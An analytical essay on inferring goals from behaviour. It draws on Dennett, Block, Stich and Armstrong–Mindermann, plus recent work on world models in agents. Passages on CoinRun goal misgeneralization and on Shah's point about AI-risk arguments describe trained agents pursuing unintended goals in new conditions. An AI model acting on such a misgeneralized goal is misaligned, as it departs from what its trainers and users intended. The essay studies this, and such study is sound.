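Dennett relied on this growth, which engineers call combinatorial explosion. He observed that a ten per cent increase in the inputs a system handles, or in the words it recognizes, tends to make its insides more complicated by orders of magnitude. Since the brain is finite, compact and quick, yet keeps learning new things, he inferred that it must have an economical way of representing things that can be extended indefinitely. The only model anyone had was a language of thought, in which beliefs are built from parts as sentences are from words. He thought it worth pursuing but far from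 certain.

In *Get Real*, Dennett took the same attitude to Block's machine, though without the arithmetic. He accepted that the machine was logically possible but denied that this mattered, since physicists would not revise their theory of magnets because someone could imagine a thing that attracted iron without a magnet's internal structure. In our world, he wrote, only an intelligent, thinking agent will ever pass the Turing test. He also thought Block was wrong to count stored answers against a system. A navigator who looks up his position in a book of tables is using answers that someone worked out earlier, and if Oscar Wilde had lain awake composing witty replies for every occasion, they would still have been his. A list of clever replies is evidence that someone or something was intelligent, though perhaps not the machine that reads it out.

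Block had already replied that a definition of intelligence has to cover every conceivable case, so even a machine that could never be built can refute it. He is right about definitions, and Dennett's own would count the robot as a believer. But an observer who treats prediction only as evidence can ignore such machines.

A system could also pass a narrow test with a smaller list of stored responses. Block points out that a restricted vocabulary and a few conversational tricks would reduce the memory needed. Even with only 1,000 sensible remarks at each turn, though, a complete list would have more entries than there are atoms in the observable universe by the 27th turn. Chess programs often play their opening moves from a stored book, so someone who tested such a program only on common openings would be testing the book. After an unusual early move, the program has to work out its own reply.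 The wider the range of new conditions, compared with what the system could have stored, the less likely it is that a list explains its success.

### A body controlled from Mars

The philosopher Christopher Peacocke imagined a human body that a computer on Mars controls by radio. The computer has a vast but finite list of what an ordinary person would do, given any history and any present stimulation, and makes the body do the same. An observer on Earth would see the body reach for water when it was thirsty, go round obstacles and try something else when a plan failed. If the controller is a list, the argument from combinatorial explosion applies to it as it does to Block's machine.

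But we could replace the list with a clever Martian who watches through the body's eyes and decides what it should do. Unlike the list, this arrangement wouldn't be too big to exist. An observer who attributed goals to the body would be right that something is pursuing goals but wrong about where it is. Block makes a related comparison with a two-way radio, which gives sensible replies because an intelligent person at the other end hears the questions. Testing behaviour in new conditions therefore doesn't settle where the system's boundary lies.

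In this case, observing the body under one more condition would help. If the observer took it into a room with metal walls that blocked the signal, it would collapse, whereas an ordinary person would not. But he would have to suspect a radio link before he thought to try this. If the Martian sat inside the skull, the observer would have to open the skull to find out.

### What an agent's competence implies about its insides

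Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that in some circumstances behaviour tells us a good deal about what goes on inside a system, whereas Block assumed that it tells us little. They define a *world model* as an estimate, with bounded error, of how likely each action is to lead from each state of the environment to each other state. They show that any agent good enough at a wide enough range of goals must have such a model encoded in its policy, which here depends on the goal it is given.

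The goals are sequences of steps, such as getting to one state, then to another, then taking a certain action there. The number of steps is the goal's depth, *n*. A goal can also offer two sequences, and completing either one achieves it. An agent's failure rate, δ, measures how far it falls short of the best possible agent. If the best agent achieves a goal 80% of the time, an agent with a failure rate of 10% achieves it at least 72% of the time.

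The proof extracts the model by offering the agent choices. Suppose we want to know how often a sticky lever releases a ball, and the agent can pull it ten times. We give the agent a goal it can achieve by getting either at most five balls or more than five, but it must commit to one of these at the start. Then we move the dividing line to six, to seven and so on. If the lever works 70% of the time, the best agent chooses "more than six" but not "more than seven". From the point where it switches, we can estimate that the lever works about two times in three, without pulling it ourselves.

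For an action that leads to a given state with probability *P*, the error in the extracted estimate is at most

√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

With *P* = 0.5 and a failure rate of 10%, the limit falls as the agent copes with longer sequences:

| Depth of goals the agent can handle | Largest possible error |
|---|---|
| 11 | 0.24 |
| 101 | 0.07 |
| 1,001 | 0.02 |

The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent can see which state it is in and can reach any state from any other, and that the probabilities of moving between states never change. The agent must have at least two actions and choose between them without randomness. It must also meet the limit on failure for every goal up to the given depth, although the proof uses only a small set of these goals. In a test with 20 states and five actions, Richens and colleagues trained agents that failed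 completely at some goals, but the researchers could still recover a fairly accurate model as long as the agents did well on average. A follow-up, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), extends the result to environments that the agent can't fully observe.

The theorem does not apply to the marble, lightning or the thermostat, because nobody can give them a wide range of multi-step goals. Richens and colleagues also prove that even a perfect agent needs no model if it aims only at what happens immediately after its next action. They point out that a policy can satisfy the older and better-known "good regulator theorem" of 1970 by doing the same thing in every situation, as a lectern does. That theorem had seemed to show that anything that controls a system, including a thermostat, must be a model of it.

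Containing a world model can still mean very little. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people use the term so broadly that even a policy for choosing actions can count as containing one. Richens and colleagues are more exact, but they say they prove only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan. Suppose Block's programmers had written a list of the best action for every goal in every situation. Their theorem would apply to the list, and we could extract an accurate world model from it. So the theorem can't distinguish a system that thinks about its goals from one that looks up what to do.

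A system that looks up its answers needs a list with at least one entry for each goal. In an environment with 20 states and five actions, there are 100 combinations of state and action, and any set of them can be a goal. That makes about 10<sup>30</sup> goals, before counting sequences. If a device small enough to fit in a cupboard did well at goals drawn at random from all of these, it could not be looking up the answers. It would have to work them out from something much shorter. The natural candidate would be a method of planning combined with a model of the environment, which takes only 2,000 probabilities to describe, 20 for each combination of state and action. Someone would still have to look inside the device to confirm this.

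## Goal-directed systems that fail the test

An observer may attribute a goal to a system that answers from a list of stored replies, when it may have none. The observer can also make the opposite mistake of concluding from a failed prediction that a system with a goal has none.

Suppose a woman has driven home by the main road every day for a year, and her neighbour thinks she wants to be home by six. He learns that the main road will close on Thursday and predicts that she will take the side road over the hill. On Thursday she drives up to the barrier and stops. She may still have wanted to be home by six. Perhaps she hadn't heard about the closure, her car can't climb the hill, the clutch failed just before the turning, or she meant to turn off but was thinking about something else.

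We can predict a system's behaviour from a goal only if we also make assumptions about what the system knows, what it can do, whether it is working properly and how well it reasons. When a prediction fails, the reason may be that one of these assumptions is false. But the neighbour could have found an excuse whatever she did on Thursday, and an attribution that fits every possible result doesn't help us predict behaviour.

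### Keeping the goal and changing the belief

Dennett wrote in 1971 that when someone surprises people, they usually first suppose that the person hadn't heard, seen or understood something, or that they themselves had misjudged how much the person wanted one thing compared with another. They question whether the person is rational only after that.

An observer who attributes a false belief should explain where it came from. Dennett tells of a man who phoned a biologist from a bar to settle a bet about whether rabbits are birds. The biologist said no, and the man said "Damn!" and hung up. Dennett thought it would take "a bit of a story" to convince us that the man had really believed rabbits were birds. In his view, a false belief starts from something like an illusion, a failing memory or a deliberate fraud, and it always depends on many true beliefs.

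Without this requirement, beliefs can be as contrived as targets. Dennett noted that standing under a tree in the rain is evidence that a man wants to stay dry only if he believes the tree will shelter him. Someone who insists that the man wants to get wet can add that he believes rain falls hardest under trees. If the man then puts up an umbrella, they must also claim that he believes umbrellas leak.

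Attributing a false belief can also improve an observer's predictions, if he does it beforehand. Dennett imagined training a man to press the button under the longer of two pictures, then showing him the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads make one of two equal lines look longer. Suppose the line that looks longer is actually slightly shorter. If the man had only learned to produce a press under the longer picture, he would get this one right. Dennett predicted that the illusion would fool him, because he would choose the line he believed was longer. The observer can work out this false belief from the drawing before the man presses a button.

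### The price of a special story

We can measure how much an excuse weakens an explanation. Suppose a girl looks for the biscuit tin every morning in one of 16 cupboards. Her father moves it every evening. On ten evenings out of twenty she sees where he puts it, and the next morning she goes straight to the right cupboard. After the other ten she goes to a wrong one.

Suppose a woman looks for the biscuit tin in one of 16 cupboards each morning, and picks the right one on 10 of 20 mornings. An observer who has no idea where she will look needs four bits for each morning. If he says that she wants the biscuits and goes to the right cupboard half the time, he needs one bit for each success and 4.9 for each failure, or 59 bits in total. If he says instead that she always goes where she believes the tin is, he needs 20 bits to specify the mornings on which her belief was false and another 39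 to specify which wrong cupboard she had in mind each time, so the total is the same.

| What the observer says | Bits for 20 mornings |
|---|---|
| She could look anywhere | 80 |
| She wants the biscuits and is right half the time | 59 |
| She wants the biscuits and had a separate false belief on each of ten mornings | 59 |
| She wants the biscuits and believes that the tin is where she last saw it | 20 |

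Telling ten separate stories saves no bits compared with saying that she is wrong half the time, and it doesn't predict what she will do on the twenty-first morning. The last description covers every morning, including the failures, and easily beats the others even if the rule about where she last saw the tin takes 20 bits to state. Her father can test it by letting her watch him move the tin, or by moving it twice while she is out.

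Dennett made a similar point about reasoning in 1971. Suppose a creature concludes B from "if A, then B" and "A" when the subject is food, but not when it is danger. An observer can allow for this by giving the creature a separate rule for each subject. As he discovers more imperfections, his predictions become "more and more cumbersome and undecidable", and eventually he stops assuming that the creature is rational and predicts its behavior from its design instead.

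No single failure refutes the attribution of a goal, but a long enough list of special stories to explain away failures does. Dennett didn't say how long the list must be. If we count bits, the observer should stop attributing the goal when stating the stories takes more bits than the goal saves, or when a description of the mechanism becomes shorter than the goal and its stories together.

### Stich's objection

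Stephen Stich (2011) objected in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, first published in 1981, that Dennett's theory leaves no room for bad reasoning. The theory tells us to attribute the beliefs and desires that a system ought to have, and a perfectly rational system believes everything that follows from its beliefs. If an astronaut put his craft into a spin, we could not explain this by saying that he made a mistake when calculating the setting by hand, or that he forgot to allow for an asteroid he could see through the window, because an ideally rational system would do neither. Nor could we say that a man who knows chocolate will give him a week of painful hives still wants the bar at the checkout. Stich added that psychologists who study mistakes in reasoning would have to regard their own findings as incoherent.

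Stich also thought that Dennett was wrong about how we react to surprises. If a boy at a lemonade stand gives him two cents too little in change, Stich's first thought is that the boy isn't yet good at sums, not that the boy believes a quarter is worth 23 cents or wants to cheat.

Stich found two replies in Dennett's writings. On the first, which Stich called the hard line, the intentional stance can't predict lapses, so predicting them requires the design or physical stance. Dennett regarded a chess player's remark that "He'll forget all about your knight after you move the queen" as a rough generalization, which would become a design-stance prediction if it were rigorously supported. Dennett also suggested that lapses should be rare, because natural selection favours creatures that form true beliefs. Stich replied that it favours useful beliefs. An animal that falls ill after eating one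 kind of berry, and then treats everything similar as poisonous, may have mostly false beliefs about food and still live longer than a less cautious animal.

On the soft line, the observer starts with an ideally rational system, gives it particular defects of memory or reasoning, and finds out by experiment which imperfect system best predicts the person. Dennett never fully endorsed this. In 1971 he compared any official allowance for error to a new rule of chess under which a game counts as legal if it has no more than some fixed number of illegal moves. Later, as Stich reports, he granted that everyone corrects their predictions with generalizations learned from experience, but insisted that the predictions still rest on a framework of what a rational agent ought to believe and want.

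The hard line makes the theory untestable if the observer credits every success to the goal and blames every failure on the design. The observer can avoid this by counting failures against the goal, as the count of bits does. The goal can then score worse than a rival description, although it still can't be used to predict a mistake.

The soft line can predict mistakes, because a supposed defect is a hypothesis. Suppose that on another day the boy sells lemonade at 35 cents, takes a dollar and gives back 75 cents, ten cents too much. The observer suspects that he takes 30 from 100 to get 70, then adds the 5 instead of subtracting it. The observer should then predict that he will give 65 cents change from a dollar when the price is 45 cents, which is ten cents too much, and the correct 60 cents when the price is 40. A boy who wanted to cheat would make mistakes in his own favour. The theory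 therefore stays testable on the soft line, provided that the observer specifies the defect before the next sale and counts the bits needed to describe it.

Dennett's chess rule is a good objection to defining belief by a permitted number of errors. Someone who only wants to predict doesn't need such a number, because he can estimate how often and how a person goes wrong, as the observer of the grid did. But he then uses perfect rationality only as a first guess.

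Stich would drop even that. He thinks that we judge others by comparison with ourselves, so we can understand mistakes we might make ourselves, while others baffle us. He gives the example of two factory employees. Oscar, an engineer, failed to halt an operation that led to an explosion, although his data logically entailed an equation that any competent engineer would recognize as a sign of trouble. His defence is that nobody could have known this, because a Cambridge professor proved the necessary theorem only six months after the accident. Otto had memorized an instruction to order an evacuation if a red light flashed, but he saw it flash and did nothing. Claiming that an evacuation never occurred to him is no excuse, and we start to look for a hidden motive.

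Oscar's failure is no evidence that he didn't want to prevent explosions, because someone who badly wanted to prevent them would have done the same. Otto's failure is good evidence against attributing that goal to him, unless we find another explanation.

### The agent that ran past the coin

A failed prediction can also show that a system has a different goal from the one the observer named. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco et al., 2022) describes a well-known early example in AI, from the game CoinRun. An AI agent steers a character through a level full of obstacles and earns a reward for getting a coin. During training, the coin was always at the end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent still went to the end. They call this *goal misgeneralization*, meaning that a system keeps its skills in new conditions but uses them to pursue a goal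 other than the one its trainers rewarded.

"Get the coin" and "get to the end" predict the same behaviour on every training level, but different behaviour once the coin is moved. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent with either goal has a 90% chance of doing what that goal predicts and a 10% chance of doing what the other predicts. A run past the coin to the end is then nine times as probable if the agent is heading for the end as it is if the agent is after the coin. If eight runs out of ten go to the end and two go to the coin, the evidence favours "get to the end" by 9<sup>6</sup>, or about 530,000 to 1.

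In the new condition, the agent still got past the obstacles, and "get to the end" predicted where it would go. The result therefore refuted the claim that its goal was the coin and supported the claim that its goal was to get to the end. An observer who had considered only the coin might have concluded that the agent had no goal.

Someone could defend the first goal by saying that the agent wants the coin but believes that coins are always at the end. This defense is more plausible than most, because the training levels could have produced exactly that belief. To test it, the researchers could put the coin in plain view beside the agent's path. An agent that wanted the coin should go and get it, and if it ran past, the defender would have to explain why it didn't recognize the coin. More training on the new levels wouldn't settle the question, although more practice did help with the mouse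 on the ice. That training would reward the agent for getting coins, so if it began to get them, it might have acquired a new goal.

The language model that Arghal and colleagues tested in 2026 kept fetching keys it didn't need, which is a weaker effect of this kind. The goal in its instructions still predicted most of its moves, so the detours didn't show that it lacked that goal.

### Nearly identical mice with very different scores

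MacDermott and colleagues score how much better a goal predicts a system's behaviour than chance does. The score covers only the situations the system actually gets into, a weakness they discuss with a citation to Langosco and co-authors. Two almost identical policies can therefore get very different scores if they differ in their first choice and then spend their time in different places.

For example, imagine two mice that would act alike in every situation except one. Both start at a fork. The left branch leads to ten pairs of doors, one after another, with cheese behind one door of each pair. Either mouse would smell the cheese and choose the correct door every time. The right branch also leads to ten pairs of doors, but without cheese, and either mouse would choose at random. At the fork, the first mouse turns left and the second turns right.

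The first mouse makes the best choice for getting cheese all 11 times, so it scores 11 × 0.69, or 7.6 nats. The second mouse can score at most 0.7, from its turn at the fork, because its other choices are random and no goal predicts them better than chance. With 100 pairs of doors in each branch, the first mouse would score 70 and the second still at most 0.7.

An observer who saw only the second score might think this mouse had hardly any interest in cheese. He would see his mistake if he put it in the left branch. He could average the score over a fixed set of starting points, but he would have to decide which points to include and how to weight them.

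MacDermott and colleagues suggest that experiments like those of Kenton and colleagues might distinguish true goals from spurious ones. A true goal would still predict behaviour when conditions change, while a spurious one would predict it only in one setting, perhaps because pursuing the true goal looks the same there. By this standard, "get the coin" was a spurious goal for the agent in CoinRun. "Get to the end" is a better candidate for the true goal, though it might also fail if the end were moved.

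### Why expect the next prediction to succeed?

*Grokking the Intentional Stance*, a 2021 post on the forum LessWrong, applies Dennett's view to AI systems. It mainly recommends asking how much sense it makes to treat a system as an agent, given the information we have, instead of asking whether it really is one. Suppose that a future language model behaves very much like an agent when prompted in a certain way, and no other way of understanding its behaviour works as well. On this view, the model with that prompt is an agent.

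Starting from needs is also difficult with AI systems, according to the post. Dennett could assume that people want food, comfort and survival, but an AI system might want almost anything, so it is harder to attribute goals to it without first looking at its behaviour.

Rohin Shah, who had earlier given the example of the twitching robot, agreed with most of this in a reply beneath the post, but he thought that it couldn't support arguments about the dangers of AI. Those arguments claim that a system with the wrong goal will do something new and disastrous once it is out in the world. Even if a goal has reliably predicted what the system did in every situation so far, none of those situations involved a disaster. Shah thought that the reason to trust the goal's predictions in a situation that does would have to come from somewhere else, such as how the system works inside, trends in the behaviour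 of earlier systems, or the kinds of system that a training method tends to produce.

Another reply in the same discussion proposed accepting a goal only if it also predicts well in new conditions. This is an improvement because it would have exposed the mistake about the coin. But even after trying a hundred new conditions, an observer can still ask Shah's question about the next one, and the reply conceded that answering it would require further assumptions about the system.

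Evolution and learning, Bennett's reasons for expecting an animal to dig for its food, are assumptions of this kind. The training in CoinRun also gave a reason to expect the agent to keep jumping over obstacles, but no reason to expect it to prefer the coin to the end of the level, because the coin had always been at the end. Shah is therefore right that past success doesn't explain why a goal should carry over to new conditions. How far we should trust past success depends on whether the past conditions varied in the respect that is about to change.

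### What makes a new condition a fair test

The runs on the grid showed that a new condition is informative only if hypotheses the observer named in advance predict different behaviour there. For the test of a goal to be fair, the system must also be able to do what the goal predicts under that condition.

A thought experiment in Dennett's 1971 paper meets both requirements. Experimenters train a mouse to take exactly four steps forward and press a bar with its nose, then move the bar an inch further away. If the mouse has only learned a series of movements, it will take four steps and poke its nose into the air. If it is trying to press the bar, it will take a fifth step, which it can plainly do. If the experimenters had hung the bar from the ceiling, the mouse would have failed to press it under either hypothesis.

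The same requirements apply to CoinRun.

| Where the coin is | If the agent wants the coin | If the agent wants to reach the end | Does the run help us choose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the end | It goes to the end | It goes to the end | No |
| On a ledge that it can reach | It jumps up to the coin | It runs past | Yes |
| On a ledge that is far too high | It doesn't get the coin | It runs past | Only if we see it try |
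| Nowhere | Unclear | It goes to the end | Only if someone says beforehand what an agent that wants the coin would do |

The observer should test the system's ability separately, as Everitt and colleagues did when they gave their language models parts of each task. In CoinRun, he could put a ledge of the same height between the agent and the end of the level. The agent has to jump onto the ledge whichever goal it has, so if it succeeds, he knows it can reach a coin at that height.

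The system also needs a chance to find out what has changed, as the thirsty rats did with the sugar solution. To rule out a breakdown, the observer can then restore the old conditions and see whether the system behaves as it did before.

These requirements are hard to meet together. If the new condition is very like the old ones, the system can probably cope with it, but the rival hypotheses will often predict the same behaviour. If the condition is very strange, the predictions may differ, but a failure may only mean that the system could not cope. Moving the bar by an inch works well because the change is small and affects the one thing on which the two hypotheses differ. The neighbour could run a similar test the next time the main road is due to close. He should make sure that the woman's car can climb the hill, tell her about the closure the evening before, and see which road she takes.

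## When several goals predict equally well

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett describes two gamblers, Jones and Brown, who find different patterns in the same data, bet on them and both get rich. He then has them interpret the beliefs and desires of a woman called Ella. If two such interpretations of a person can both keep predicting well, even a fair test of predictive success won't always pick out one goal.

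### Two patterns in one frame

Jones and Brown start with a frame of printed dots and bet on the next dot in the series. Jones bets on a bar code pattern (ten black dots, ten white, and so on) and allows for a lot of noise when he chooses his odds. Brown has found some regularity in the dots that Jones dismisses as noise. Brown's pattern is harder to calculate, but he expects only 5% of his bets to fail. Brown says Jones's pattern is a mere appearance. Jones replies that he would be broke if it were an illusion.

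Suppose Jones is wrong about 30% of the dots and both men bet £1 at even odds. Jones gains 40p a bet on average and Brown gains 90p. But if Jones can work out nine bets in the time Brown needs for four, each makes £3.60 on average in that time. Dennett thought that this trade-off between a simple pattern with many errors and a complicated one with few was everywhere in nature, and that we had usually evolved to favour one or the other.

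Brown accepts the bar code pattern and adds to it, so the two men don't really contradict each other about the frame. Anyone with enough time could switch to Brown's pattern and lose nothing. Dennett needed a harder case, in which neither account contains the other.

### Ella

Jones and Brown now each attribute a set of beliefs, desires and intentions to Ella. The two sets are broadly similar but differ in detail, so their predictions sometimes differ. In Dennett's most dramatic case, Brown predicts that she will decide to kill herself and Jones disagrees.

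Suppose that each man makes 100 yes-or-no predictions about her, with these results:

| | Predictions | Jones right | Brown right |
|---|---|---|---|
| They agree and are right | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| They agree and are wrong | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| They disagree | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| Total | 100 | 88 | 88 |

If Ella kills herself, Brown's prediction was right. But Jones had allowed for about twelve wrong predictions in a hundred, and he can count this as one of them. Dennett thought that this was no more ad hoc than Brown dismissing a wrong prediction about whether Ella would order the steak or the lobster. Her suicide would matter far more than her dinner order, but each is a single prediction and carries similar weight as evidence about the two interpretations, unless one of the men was much more confident about it.

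Dennett thought an interpretation was simply wrong if it needed a string of far-fetched stories to support it. One such story would be that Ella didn't know the gun was loaded because some fantasy made her take the bullets for chocolates wrapped in foil. But he claimed that two interpretations could both avoid this problem, stay compact and reliable over the long run, and still disagree about a crucial case.

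A closer look at Ella might decide between Jones and Brown. Dennett agreed that the evidence must favour Brown in the last seconds before she acts, and added that enough detail might have revealed the outcome earlier. But anyone who collects that detail has switched from predicting from Ella's beliefs and desires to predicting from her design or her physics. Jones and Brown both ignored such details to make predictions they could actually work out, and both expected to be wrong now and then.

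A third observer who knew both interpretations could predict Ella's behavior better than either man. When Jones and Brown agreed, he would expect them to be right 95% of the time, and when they disagreed he would toss a coin. With the figures above, Jones and Brown would each need about 53 bits to record what Ella did on the 100 occasions, and he would need 39. Stating two interpretations takes more bits than stating one, so he would have to make a great many predictions before his savings made up the difference. Even then he would have no view about whether Ella intended to kill herself, and would know only that her interpreters were unreliable on that kind of question.

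Dennett concluded that there could be two equally real patterns in what Ella does, and "no deeper fact" that makes one of them the description of her real beliefs. He had earlier described two people who agree exactly about what an artefact will do but interpret it as two different Turing machines. Both people think it occasionally makes errors, but they disagree about which steps are the errors. He thought the question of which machine it really is has no answer.

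He argued only that such a tie is possible, and gave no real example. An exact tie over a lifetime seems unlikely, but a near tie would be almost as hard to break. If Jones were right 88.5% of the time and Brown 87.5%, it would take about 5,500 predictions before the evidence favoured Jones by a thousand to one.

### Thermometers and ciphers

W. V. Quine argued that two manuals for translating an unknown language could both fit everything its speakers did and still disagree with each other. Dennett and the philosopher Donald Davidson both accepted this argument but drew different lessons from it. Davidson, as Dennett quotes him, thought Quine's conclusion nearly trivial. The air can be at 32 degrees Fahrenheit and 0 degrees Celsius at once, and nobody concludes that temperature isn't real. Two interpreters can likewise use different sentences to describe the same facts about what someone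 thinks.

Some differences between goals don't affect predictions. The commuter's utility function assigned scores of 10, 6 and 0 to three possible evenings. Doubling every score and adding 5 gives 25, 17 and 5, and a rational chooser with these scores makes the same choices in every situation, so there is no reason to ask which set is the real one.

But Dennett was right that the comparison with Fahrenheit and Celsius doesn't fit Ella. A formula converts one scale into the other, and people using different scales never bet differently on whether the pond will freeze because of it. Jones and Brown do bet differently, and no formula converts one man's account into the other's.

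McCarthy's comparison with code-breaking suggests that observers who disagree about a goal should come to agree if they keep watching. A cipher that replaces each letter with another has about 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> possible keys, but English is so regular that each extra letter of the message rules out about nine in ten of the remaining wrong keys. After about 28 letters, only one key is likely to be left.

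Watching Ella for longer eliminates most interpretations in this way, because most would soon predict her behaviour less well than Jones's or Brown's. But the code-breaker can reject a wrong key at once, because it turns the message into gibberish, whereas Jones and Brown both allow for errors, so neither has to give up after one. More behaviour separates two interpretations only if one keeps predicting less well than the other.

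### A goal and a way of pursuing it

Jones and Brown at least disagree sometimes. Two attributions can also be as different as possible and never lead to different predictions.

A woman sets her alarm for six every night, and every morning she turns it off and sleeps until eight. Perhaps she wants to get up early but has no willpower, or perhaps she wants to sleep until eight and just enjoys the idea of getting up early. Her behaviour depends on both her goal and her way of pursuing it, and we see only the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call the way of pursuing goals a *planner*, a rule that takes any utility function and returns a policy. The planner contains all of the person's rationality, irrationality and biases.

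They were writing about computer programs that try to learn what people want by watching them. Such programs usually assume that people are rational apart from random slips, which works badly for mistakes that people repeat. A program that watched the woman for a year would infer that she wanted to sleep until eight, because random slips would not happen every morning.

Without some assumption about the planner, behaviour doesn't constrain the goal at all. For any policy and any utility function, some planner maps the utility function to the policy, since a planner can ignore the utility function and return that policy regardless. Armstrong and Mindermann call their proof of this trivial. Less trivial cases arise when a man at a counter can take tea or coffee and takes tea.

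| His goal | His way of pursuing it | What he takes |
|---|---|---|
| Tea is worth 1 and coffee 0 | Take whatever is worth most | Tea |
| Tea is worth −1 and coffee 0 | Take whatever is worth least | Tea |
| Tea and coffee are both worth 0 | Take tea, whatever it is worth | Tea |

The man in the first row is fully rational and likes tea. The man in the second row dislikes tea and is fully anti-rational, so he always chooses the option he values least. Suppose the counter offers coffee and water instead, and water is worth −1 to the first man and 1 to the second. Both men still act alike and take coffee, which is worth 0 to each of them. The first takes it because it is worth more to him than water, and the second because it is worth less.

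Some pairs of goals predict the same actions in any conditions an experimenter chooses. On the ice that Kenton and colleagues imagined, a mouse gets the cheese 70% of the time by stepping right and 30% by stepping left. A mouse that values cheese at 1 and picks the higher average steps right. So does a mouse that values cheese at −1 and picks the lower average, because −0.7 is lower than −0.3. If the experimenter makes the ice so bad that the percentages swap, both mice will learn to step left. The same change would expose a mouse that steps right out of habit, because it would keep stepping right.

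Armstrong and Mindermann therefore distinguish this problem from two already familiar ones. Rescaling a utility function makes no difference, as with the commuter's numbers. Goals that predict the same behaviour in one setting may predict different behaviour in another, as they did in CoinRun when the researchers moved the coin. But uncertainty about the planner can remain however many settings we observe.

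Which goal the man has also matters to anyone who wants to help him. Suppose a waiter has to choose for him and has no idea how the man's behaviour relates to his goals. If values run from −1 to 1, the worst mistake loses 2, as when the waiter brings tea worth −1 and coffee was worth 1. Tossing a coin reduces the worst average loss to 1, and no other method guarantees less. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a general result of this kind, that someone who doesn't know the goal can't guarantee an average loss below half of the greatest possible loss.

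### Why the simplest pair need not be right

The usual remedy for having too many hypotheses is to prefer the simplest, and Armstrong and Mindermann's more surprising claim is that this doesn't work here. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity. Their argument has three steps:

1. Given any goal and planner that fit the behaviour, a very short program can apply the planner to the goal and output the behaviour. So no such pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself.
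2. A very short program can also turn a description of the behaviour into a pair. It labels the whole description as the planner and sets the goal to zero.
3. This empty pair is therefore about as simple as any pair can be, and a preference for simplicity tends to favour it over a realistic account of somebody's goals and biases.

The anti-rational pair is also a problem because reversing the signs of both the goal and the planner adds only a few bits of complexity. Simplicity therefore barely distinguishes a person from someone who has the opposite goals and acts to defeat those goals.

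This is consistent with the count of bits on the grid, where naming one cell as the target gave the shortest description of 200 moves. An observer could use the same 304 bits to say that the system has no goal, only a way of moving that takes it closer to that cell nine times in ten. He could also say that the system wants to get away from the cell and is so bad at it that nine moves in ten take it closer. The short description shows a structure in the moves that someone can state by naming a cell, but it doesn't show whether the cell is part of what the system wants or of how it works.

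Armstrong and Mindermann concede that someone could contrive a programming language in which their claim is false. They argue that it holds in any reasonable language, but they grant that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable. A contrived language wouldn't help an observer much, because the observer would have to know the true pair already to choose one that favoured it.

### Replies

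One reply uses Davidson's thermometer analogy. Perhaps the rational tea-lover and the anti-rational tea-hater are the same man described on two scales, and we convert between them by changing a sign. The tea-hater never avoids tea, never regrets drinking it and never arranges his life to drink less of it. If "wanting" is our word for whatever guides a person's choices, he wants tea. This seems right about a creature that is completely anti-rational, and we lose nothing by not counting its hatred of tea as a separate possibility.

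Counting bits is much less convincing in the case of the woman with the alarm clock. Suppose she moves the clock across the room and pays a friend to telephone her at six. The story that she wants to get up but lacks willpower explains this easily, while the story that she wants to sleep until eight needs an extra explanation. Counting bits may well favour the first story over the second. It still can't favour the first story over one in which she has the opposite goal and acts against it, or over an account with no goal at all.

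Another reply is that observers never have the perfect knowledge of a person's policy that Armstrong and Mindermann grant them. An observer with a finite record has to predict things he hasn't seen. Someone who says only that the man "does what he does" can't predict what he will choose from a new menu, while someone who says that he likes tea can. So prediction in new conditions still rules out lazy versions of the empty account. But someone who defends the view that the man hates tea can predict the new choice equally well, and for the same reason.

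Dennett would attribute desires by starting from what the creature needs. Mice need food, so he would say that the mouse that gets cheese wants cheese. Evolution doesn't guarantee this, because natural selection acts on what animals do. A mouse that hated food but sought out what it hated would eat just as much and leave just as many descendants. Armstrong and Mindermann also point out that people's goals are certainly not the same as evolution's.

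Armstrong and Mindermann use the term *normative assumption* for a premise about goals or planners that nobody can deduce from behaviour alone, such as a premise about the system's needs or the premise that it is rational. They compare the situation to David Hume's argument that no set of facts about what is implies what ought to be. They don't conclude that inferring goals is hopeless. People regularly judge one another irrational and often agree about it, which Armstrong and Mindermann take as a sign that people share such assumptions. Dennett made a normative assumption in the first step of his procedure, in which the observer decides to treat the thing as a rational agent. The proof shows that he needed some assumption of this kind.

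### Consistency instead of prediction

Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, ask whether we can consistently interpret a system as having beliefs and a goal, rather than whether one goal predicts better than its rivals. (A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which the agent can't see the state of the world and has to infer it from signals.) They assume that we already know how the system works, which they admit is a strong assumption.

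The systems they consider have an internal state, which may change partly by chance when a signal arrives, and an output that depends only on that state. An interpretation assigns a belief to each internal state. It is consistent if, whenever a signal changes the state, the new state's belief is the one that Bayes' rule requires after that signal, and if each state's output is the best action for an agent with that state's belief and the attributed goal.

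Biehl and Virgo's worked example comes from a 1978 paper by E. J. Sondik. The machine's whole internal state is a number between 0 and 1. It gives output 1 when the number is below 0.1188 and output 2 otherwise. They interpret the number as the machine's degree of belief that the world is in the first of two hidden states. Suppose the number is 0.5, so the machine gives output 2, and it then receives signal 2.

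In the imagined world, output 2 is followed by the first state half the time if the world was already in it and 40% of the time if it wasn't, so the probability of the first state is now 0.45. Signal 2 comes 10% of the time from the first state and 60% of the time from the second. By Bayes' rule, the belief should become

(0.45 × 0.1) / (0.45 × 0.1 + 0.55 × 0.6) = 0.045 / 0.375 = 0.12

The machine itself runs on an arithmetical formula with no worlds or beliefs in it, which also moves the number from 0.5 to 0.12. If signal 2 arrives again, both calculations give about 0.105, which is below 0.1188, so the machine switches to output 1.

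The goal in this example can also be reversed. Biehl and Virgo list the pay-offs as rewards, but with the numbers they print, the machine's choices are the best ones only if the numbers are costs. When the machine is certain of the first state, for example, it picks the output with a pay-off of 0 over the one with a pay-off of 4. Someone who still treats the numbers as rewards can say that the machine is trying to collect as little as possible, and will predict all its choices correctly.

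The beliefs attributed to a machine can be consistent without being correct, because the interpretation depends on the machine, not on the world around it. A machine can reason flawlessly from false beliefs and act badly as a result. Whether a system's beliefs are true is therefore a separate question from whether its actions make sense given those beliefs, though a failed prediction doesn't distinguish the two.

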